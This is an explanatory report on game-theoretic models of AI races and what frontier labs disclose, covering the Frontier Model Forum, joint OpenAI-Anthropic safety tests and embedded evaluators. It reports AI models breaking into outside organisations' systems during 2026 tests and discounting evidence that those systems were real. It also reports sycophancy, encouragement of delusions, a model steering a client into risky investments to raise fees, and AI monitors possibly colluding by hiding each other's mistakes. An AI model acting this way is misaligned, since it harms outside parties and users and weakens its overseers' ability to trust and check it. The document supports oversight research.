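| Large gap | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme, which it had been treating as a low priority, and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Most states that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up.

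The missile race is a less convincing argument for openness. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the Americans had learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to their own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning it was ahead. All four cases also illustrate the model rather than test it, since other cases might have supported it less well.

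The race to build the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It spent heavily to finish sooner, and later went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If other races go the same way, openness will be most useful early in the race, and states will face the most pressure to abandon it later.

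In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say that top AI labs regularly published results about capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which one would not expect from the older model. They argue that labs did so because AI research was too uncertain for cutting corners to be worthwhile. That may be less true now. They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and each new frontier model is largely an iteration of the last. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one theoretical model, including their own.

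### Sharing safety knowledge

Rivals could keep their capabilities secret and still tell each other how to make AI systems safer. This could help or do harm, depending on how they use the knowledge.

The results so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races where the loser's system can cause one, for example because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Weak competitors take more care in these races, because their choices matter even if they lose. But each side also gets less of the benefit from its own precautions, as with countries cutting pollution, so it is tempted to leave the work to the other, and this second effect is stronger. If both sides' precautions count equally and e = 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities may choose a safety level as low as 55 percent of what they would have chosen if only the winner's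 precautions counted.

In these races, capable competitors cause more of the added danger than weak ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers focus more on the leaders and give them reasons to be careful, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them. This suggestion is drawn from the model but isn't one of its results, because nobody in the model can share knowledge.

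GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an online tool from an AI governance research group, asks a more general question. If researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, or make them act according to human values, and tell every company and government, will AI systems always become safer? *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post introducing the tool, says that safety research alone may not be enough, because people also have to think about how to use its results.

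A small change to the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows why. With e = 1 and μ = 2, if none of the five teams from before knows its capability, each chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If researchers then publish a method that halves how much every precaution slows a team down, the effect is the same as doubling μ. The teams raise their safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

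Suppose the researchers instead publish a method that gives every team the first 0.2 of safety without slowing it down. If the teams kept s at 0.4, they could all move faster, so none would gain an advantage. Going beyond 0.4 would slow a team down as much as before. The teams therefore still choose 0.4 and use the method only to gain speed, and the chance of disaster is still 60 percent. The method would help only if it gave them more than the 0.4 they were already choosing.

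Sharing safety knowledge therefore works best if it makes additional precautions easier to take. A method that only replaces precautions companies already take may just lead them to develop AI faster.

### When rivals can respond

In all these races, each side chooses its safety level once, so it can't promise to be careful if the other side is, or become less careful after the other breaks a promise. Both are possible in the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, described earlier, because the two firms can change speed at any moment.

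Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. A firm can race at speed 1 or pace at a lower speed, g, which keeps it exactly level with safety.

For simplicity, suppose that the risk of disaster per unit of time, or hazard, is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms slow down from 1 to g, the growth rate of their profits falls by (1 − g)(α − β), because each loses some growth but also suffers less from its rival's. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader's growth rate falls by (1 − g)α. These two amounts are the cutoffs:

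- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety can't keep pacing in equilibrium, because even slowing down together costs them more than the danger they avoid.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

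With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh replace a hazard that varies with the leader's distance from safety with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

In their example, this equivalent hazard is 0.9, so both equilibria exist, and firms discount the future at a rate of r = 3. The leader is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows down to let the rival catch up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's total discounted profit is 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit. If it races from the start, the figure is 0.3448. Slowing down loses it about 1.5 percent, so it should race against a rival that always races.

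Under the same formulas, the leader would get 0.3699 if the rival caught up and then paced. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is at least 17 percent likely to do the same once they are level. The outcome depends on trust, as in a stag hunt, but the leader needs only a little trust to make slowing down worthwhile.

### How long cheating stays hidden

The threat of a race can keep firms from cheating only if their rivals would find out. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the rival notices cheating after one round, and cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5.

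Suppose the rival takes k rounds to notice. A company that cheats now gets 5 points k times, instead of the 3 it gets by cooperating, before its payoff drops to 1. Cooperating is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

For cooperating to be worth at least as much as cheating, δ has to be at least 0.84 with a four-round delay (k = 4) and at least 0.94 with a twelve-round delay (k = 12). At δ = 0.8, a four-round delay raises the total value of cheating from 9 points to 16.8, more than the 15 from cooperating.

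AI companies can have a lag like this because they develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to bring in profits or create risk. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has gone faster, and races from then on.

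Take the same values as before (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5) with a constant hazard of 0.75, which is between the two cutoffs. The payoffs come from how fast profits shrink in value once discounting and the risk of disaster are included:

- If both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 and there is no hazard. Their value shrinks at a rate of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4.
- If one firm secretly races while the other paces, the cheat's profits grow at 1.5 but it faces the hazard. Their value shrinks at 3 − 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25.
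- If both firms race, profits grow at 1 and the hazard remains. Their value shrinks at 3 − 1 + 0.75 = 2.75.

A cheat spends L units of time in the second situation and the rest in the third, so it gets

(1 − exp(−2.25L)) / 2.25 + exp(−2.25L) / 2.75.

A cheat gets 0.364 if its rival finds out at once, which is less than the 0.4 from pacing, and 0.444 if its rival never finds out. Cheating and pacing give the same result when the lag before the rival finds out, L, is about 0.27, so pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than that. By then the cheat's profits are about 30 percent higher than if it had kept pacing, and it keeps its lead even after the rival starts to race.

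This isn't a number of months. The unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, which multiplies its profits by about 7.4 if its rival stands still. What matters more is how the longest tolerable lag changes with the danger:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
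| 1 or more | Pacing survives at any lag |

Fast disclosure is most important when the technology is moderately dangerous. Firms that think the danger is small will race however much they know about each other, while those that think it is very large have reason to hold back even without that knowledge. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's systems, could speed up disclosure by reporting on models before their release.

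A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing together is an equilibrium whatever the lag. The model also assumes that an unreleased system can't cause a disaster. If it can, a company might create serious danger before its rivals see anything.

### When faster detection makes things worse

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which shortening the lag does not always help. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm that stops can't tell its rival directly, so the rival finds out after a random delay. The rival might also be a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust in this model is the probability that the rival is rational and will stop once it sees that the other firm has.

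Suppose that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and that a disaster has a 63 percent chance of happening within a year if either firm continues. Each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. When news takes three years to arrive on average, both rational firms stopping at once is still an equilibrium, although racing forever is another. When it takes one year, both firms race until there is a disaster in every equilibrium. When it takes six months, stopping becomes worthwhile again.

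A one-year delay is a problem because it makes waiting attractive. Each firm would like to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes three years, waiting is too dangerous, so a rational firm is better off stopping at the agreed time. If it takes one year, waiting is less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. If it takes six months, a firm can stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

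A government that improved monitoring only a little could therefore make an agreement harder to keep. This happens only at intermediate levels of trust, and which levels count as intermediate depends on the danger. When the danger is lower, 8 percent trust might be far too little for anyone to stop. The result also depends on stopping being permanent. If firms could start again, they would risk less by stopping first and might not need to wait for confirmation.

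If firms know that their rivals are rational, faster news does help. With the same numbers, racing forever is an equilibrium only when news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to countries, such as the United States and China.

### Seeing capability and seeing conduct

Computer programs can sometimes see even more than this, because one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program might cooperate only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it will cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a program that defects, because the remaining copy would then defect too. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied eight programs that could see each other to varying degrees. In one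 set of simulations, all the programs ended up defecting when their information removed 47 percent of their uncertainty about which opponent they faced, and all ended up cooperating when it removed 48 percent. This sharp threshold comes from a small, hand-picked set of programs, so large AI models may behave differently. The paper also proves a more general result: if each player can change what its program does without changing what its opponent sees, transparency doesn't affect which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Cooperation between programs can also be harmful. If people use one AI system to check another, the two might collude by hiding each other's mistakes.

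That result helps explain why the models of AI races disagree. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals who learn each other's capabilities find out how close the race is. They have no agreement to keep, so they can use this information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms observe each other's capabilities repeatedly, so they can tell whether a rival has gone faster than it should have, and respond. Knowing this gives both firms a reason to keep to the safe speed.

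A company can provide either kind of information without the other. It could publish accurate test results for its best model while secretly speeding up work on the next one. Its rivals would then know how close the race was, but not whether they could rely on the company to slow down. It could also keep its models' capabilities secret but let an outsider confirm that it was keeping to an agreed speed. Its rivals could then trust the agreement without learning exactly how far they had to go to overtake the company.

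## What do AI companies share with one another and the public?

The open publishing that Avin praised in 2017 was normal at the time. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper that June. OpenAI's founders had promised in December 2015 to strongly encourage their researchers to publish papers and code. But in its April 2018 charter, the company said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

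In 2019 OpenAI tested a new approach, releasing a language model in stages. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

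Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that academics couldn't check its claims or work on defences without the model. OpenAI replied that the field needed to practise holding things back before more dangerous models arrived. The delay didn't last long. In August 2019, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model.

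OpenAI gave only safety reasons for withholding GPT-2, but competition soon became a reason too. In its May 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI still disclosed the model's size and the mix of data used to train it. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Google became more secretive at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean had told Google's AI researchers to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

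When a company has both commercial and safety reasons to keep a method secret, it doesn't have to decide which matters more, and outsiders can't tell which does. OpenAI's reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model was clearer, because it released the model once it was less worried about misuse. No leading company has promised to publish its training methods once it is safe to do so.

### Scoring what companies publish

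Since 2023, academics at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored large AI developers on how much they tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), looked for 100 kinds of information and gave a company one point for each it disclosed. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

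The 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies said least about what goes into a model:

| Subject | Points available | Average score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other resources | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, its risks and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use of the model after release | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

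OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for resources. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, adds that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Most companies publish test results for capabilities and risks, but seldom in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good result comes from the model having seen the questions before.

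The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the index seems to show a sharp fall of 17 points in 2025. Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged about 22. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly 8 of the 17 points.

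But companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached prepared a report on their own practices. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did, and Anthropic was among those that stopped. Some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, which had the third-highest score in 2025, published figures for its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not the next year. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

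Companies earn points on the index for disclosing information, not for the quality of what they disclose. A company could describe weak safety tests clearly and get full marks for them. Releasing a model's weights, the trained parameters that let others run it, doesn't guarantee a high score. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights but scored 32 and 26.

### Warnings between rivals

Companies tell each other some things they don't tell the public. Much of this goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the industry set up in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

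In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that company experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what it should cover. Sharing is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and ways to corrupt its training data;
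- threats, including who might try to break into or manipulate a model, and how;
- "capabilities of concern", such as abilities that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or let a model act on its own in dangerous ways.

Only the last category has much to do with how advanced a company's models are. The agreement could cover a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, but sharing is voluntary, so the company decides whether to disclose it.

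The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged information in these areas, including collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. They had also used this information to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have both harmless and harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership. The update doesn't give the number of warnings, name the companies that sent them or describe a case in which one prevented harm. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't see whether or how anyone enforces it.

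The secrecy is partly deliberate, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The commenter suggested that secrecy might also persuade a company's lawyers and press officers to let it share worrying safety research with other labs. Rivals would then be better informed, but customers and governments would have to trust companies to act on what they learned.

The members also have a common interest in protecting their products. According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post retelling a Bloomberg story from April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were distilling their models, which means training other models on their outputs. This cooperation has more to do with protecting their lead than with making models safer.

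In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer rules and protections to encourage companies to share information. It also described less formal exchanges with governments, in which a company might brief officials on a new capability or on early results from attempts to make its own model misbehave.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. They showed each other the results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and both published on 27 August. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), covers tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI's report (OpenAI, 2025) covers tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

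Neither company gave the other much special access. Both used the public API, which lets any software developer send requests to a model. The main exception was that each company turned off some of the external filters that normally block dangerous requests. This let the testers see how the models themselves behaved, but it means the results don't describe ChatGPT or the Claude app, which have extra protections.

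For much of its testing, Anthropic had an AI agent built on Claude play users in simulated conversations. Each misuse score combined about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 graded them, usually without being told which model it was grading. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company to be "egregiously misaligned", but all of them behaved worryingly in some tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 most readily helped with harmful requests, including planning attacks, often without the user giving an elaborate excuse. In one test, a simulated financial adviser asked GPT-4.1 to propose investments for a cautious 68-year-old widow. The model proposed putting more than half her money into shares and other risky assets, and calculated that this would roughly triple the adviser's fees.

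Every model except o3 was also sometimes sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users too much. Some models at first told users with apparent delusions to get help, but began to encourage the delusions after a few turns.

In OpenAI's tests, Claude did very well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, users tried to trick models into revealing a secret password, and both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. But Claude was generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to reveal whether a model makes up facts, Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

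Anthropic used a Claude model to grade the conversations, which could have biased its results in Claude's favor. It still concluded that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, since each knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them.

Anthropic didn't test o3-pro in the exercise because the company's tools didn't work well with that model's API. It also couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, though OpenAI could read some of Claude's reasoning and printed excerpts from it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports came out, so by publication the results described its previous generation of models. Neither company examined the other's unreleased models, safety budget or rules for deciding whether to release a model.

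The exchange was new in that each company used tests it had developed for itself and let a competitor publish unflattering results, though other researchers with API access could have run many similar tests. OpenAI said some of Anthropic's scenarios covered behaviour outside its usual tests, and Anthropic said OpenAI's results taught it about limitations in its own models. This was the kind of small-step exchange Askell and colleagues recommended, because each company took a similar risk and neither would have lost much if the other had backed out.

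The joint testing didn't make the companies trust each other in general. On 1 August, after the testing but before the companies published their reports, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. OpenAI wrote about making "future iterations" easier, but the two companies don't appear to have published a second round.

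### Incidents in 2026

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. These disclosures required more openness than the joint exercise, because the companies had to admit real failures that affected outsiders.

Anthropic disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September and described them in unusual detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It explained that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. It also criticised the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

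At least two incidents involving OpenAI's agents drew attention. In one safety test, a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. Australia's government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A government review made 18 recommendations, including that Australia consider mandatory deadlines for reporting such incidents. The government accepted all 18 on 10 November.

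The companies disclosed incidents in very different ways. Anthropic discussed causes and judged its models' conduct, while the Australian government thought OpenAI had told it too little. It is hard to compare how quickly the companies reported incidents, because the date a company publishes an account doesn't show when it discovered the incident or told the victim. Some jurisdictions now require companies to report serious incidents, but the industry has no common format for telling the public about them.

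Companies would also find these incidents the hardest to hide, because an organisation that discovers an intruder can investigate and tell others. But if a model tries to escape from a test and fails, nobody outside the company has to know. The Australian review recommended looking at ways to protect those who report near misses as well as incidents. However, the law firm Piper Alderman points out that the government has not yet specified in its plans for mandatory reporting whether anyone could use the information in a report for other purposes. A company that expected its report to appear in a lawsuit would have a reason to say as little as possible.

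### What companies say about their plans

Companies have usually said least about how fast they plan to develop AI, although this changed somewhat in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

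The three companies were also talking in private. In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. An OpenAI spokesperson said on 15 September that discussions had been under way since July. The same day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies didn't need an exemption from competition law to work together on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for such an exemption.

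Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies wanted to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, decide how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The companies had wanted the federal government to be involved, but a draft executive order had failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

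The authority could make information about safety practice and incidents much easier to compare. But its enforcement powers are still unclear. According to 李, the working group hadn't decided who could join or whether the authority would run tests itself. The group didn't expect Meta or many developers of open models to take part in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry worried that the authority would become a barrier to competitors who had no say in its standards.

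In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six other companies joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to disclose their most advanced models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to provide early warnings. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

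Neither the authority's planned functions nor these promises include telling rivals how fast a company is working on its next model. A statement like Altman's is about plans, but competitors can't safely rely on it unless they can see what the company is doing.

### Do the payoffs explain the pattern?

Much of this sharing is consistent with self-interest. Suppose company A discovers a jailbreak that works on its own models and on company B's. If A says nothing and someone uses the jailbreak against B, A might win some of B's customers. But the public might also trust AI less, or regulators might restrict the whole industry. A has a reason to warn B if the loss of trust and new restrictions would hurt A more than the extra business would help it. A warning may also encourage B to warn A in future.

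A has reason not to share a better training method, because telling B about it would help B compete without sparing A any damage. So it makes sense for A to exchange jailbreaks but keep its training methods to itself, whether or not it cares about safety. Sharing details about training data is also risky because copyright holders can use them in court. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

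Companies share some information about their models' capabilities. They publish test scores for released models because they want customers to know what the models can do, but announcing an unreleased model's abilities would show rivals how far they had to go to catch up. Safety practice should be easier to share, but a company that disclosed its safety budget might look bad if a rival spent more, and might reveal how much it was spending on everything else.

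Incentives don't fully explain what companies disclose, and it is easy to invent ones that fit a pattern after the fact. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs have the three highest scores on the index, and all three sell mainly to other businesses, which may want detailed information before they buy. But Amazon also aims its models at businesses, and it scored far lower. Wan and colleagues attribute the wide differences between companies mainly to how much each one values transparency, rather than to industry-wide pressures.

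Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing the scores may bring the worst companies up to the average without getting the leading AI companies to reveal much more.

An agreement to slow down would depend most on knowing what companies are doing with unreleased models. Neither jailbreak warnings nor tests of earlier models reveal this. The Forum's members may tell each other about a dangerous new capability, but they don't have to. Rivals may therefore face the kind of lag Fudenberg and Koh describe.

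## How can outsiders check what a company says about itself?

Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. He may well have meant it, but no law required the company to keep his promise, and a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down could have promised the same thing.

Economists call statements like this cheap talk. In the stag hunt described earlier, a careless company B gets 3 points if company A is careful, but only 2 if A is careless too. B therefore wants A to be careful even when B plans to cut corners, so it would promise to be careful either way. Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). But Gary Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) reports an experiment with similar payoffs, played for small sums, in which players cooperated much more often when one of them could announce a plan first.

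Suppose A thinks B is as likely to be careless as careful. If both kinds of company always promise to be careful, the promise tells A nothing, and p stays at 1/2, below the 2/3 that A needs. If half of careless companies wouldn't dare to make the promise, then hearing it raises p to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3,

which is just enough. So a useful promise doesn't have to be completely reliable, as long as a good share of careless companies would avoid making it.

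A careless company might avoid claiming to be careful because the claim is expensive to back up, because someone can check it, or because the company would be punished for lying. In the stag hunt, a careless company gains 1 point if its rival believes it is careful. If outsiders catch a lie with probability d and the penalty is F, lying leaves the company worse off on average when dF is more than 1. With a 25 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than 4 points. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a successful lie is worth 4 points, it has to be more than 16. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers, or a rival that speeds up in response.

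Outsiders sometimes can't check even a specific claim. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that this left the public with only OpenAI's word. Other claims are too vague to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove, and that investigators should concentrate on producing evidence.

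### Evaluators inside the companies

Ajeya Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, though she was writing in a personal capacity. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, which Amodei had promised in his September essay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

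CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR evaluators at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic will generally try to share those details when they really matter. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

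Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information, according to Anthropic's post as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators with less access can have fewer publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

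Giving up the veto makes Anthropic's promise more credible, because a company that expected bad findings would have more to lose by giving it up. Such a company would have much less to lose if it could still steer evaluators away from its worst problems.

OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's post, which says that assessors can get model checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms in more detail:

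| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
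| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also request delays in publication.

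Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep a true statement out of a report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the agreements fall well short of this. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve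 OpenAI before they can talk substantively. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important gap, because a rival would want to know this when deciding whether to trust a promise to slow down. OpenAI and Transluce do intend to run a second assessment in early 2027, which would look at how test results affect decisions to release models.

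### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That study was separate from the embedded team's work, but it gives some idea of what an outsider with good access can find out. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI had caused much of the increase.

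METR checked Anthropic's August risk report against a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

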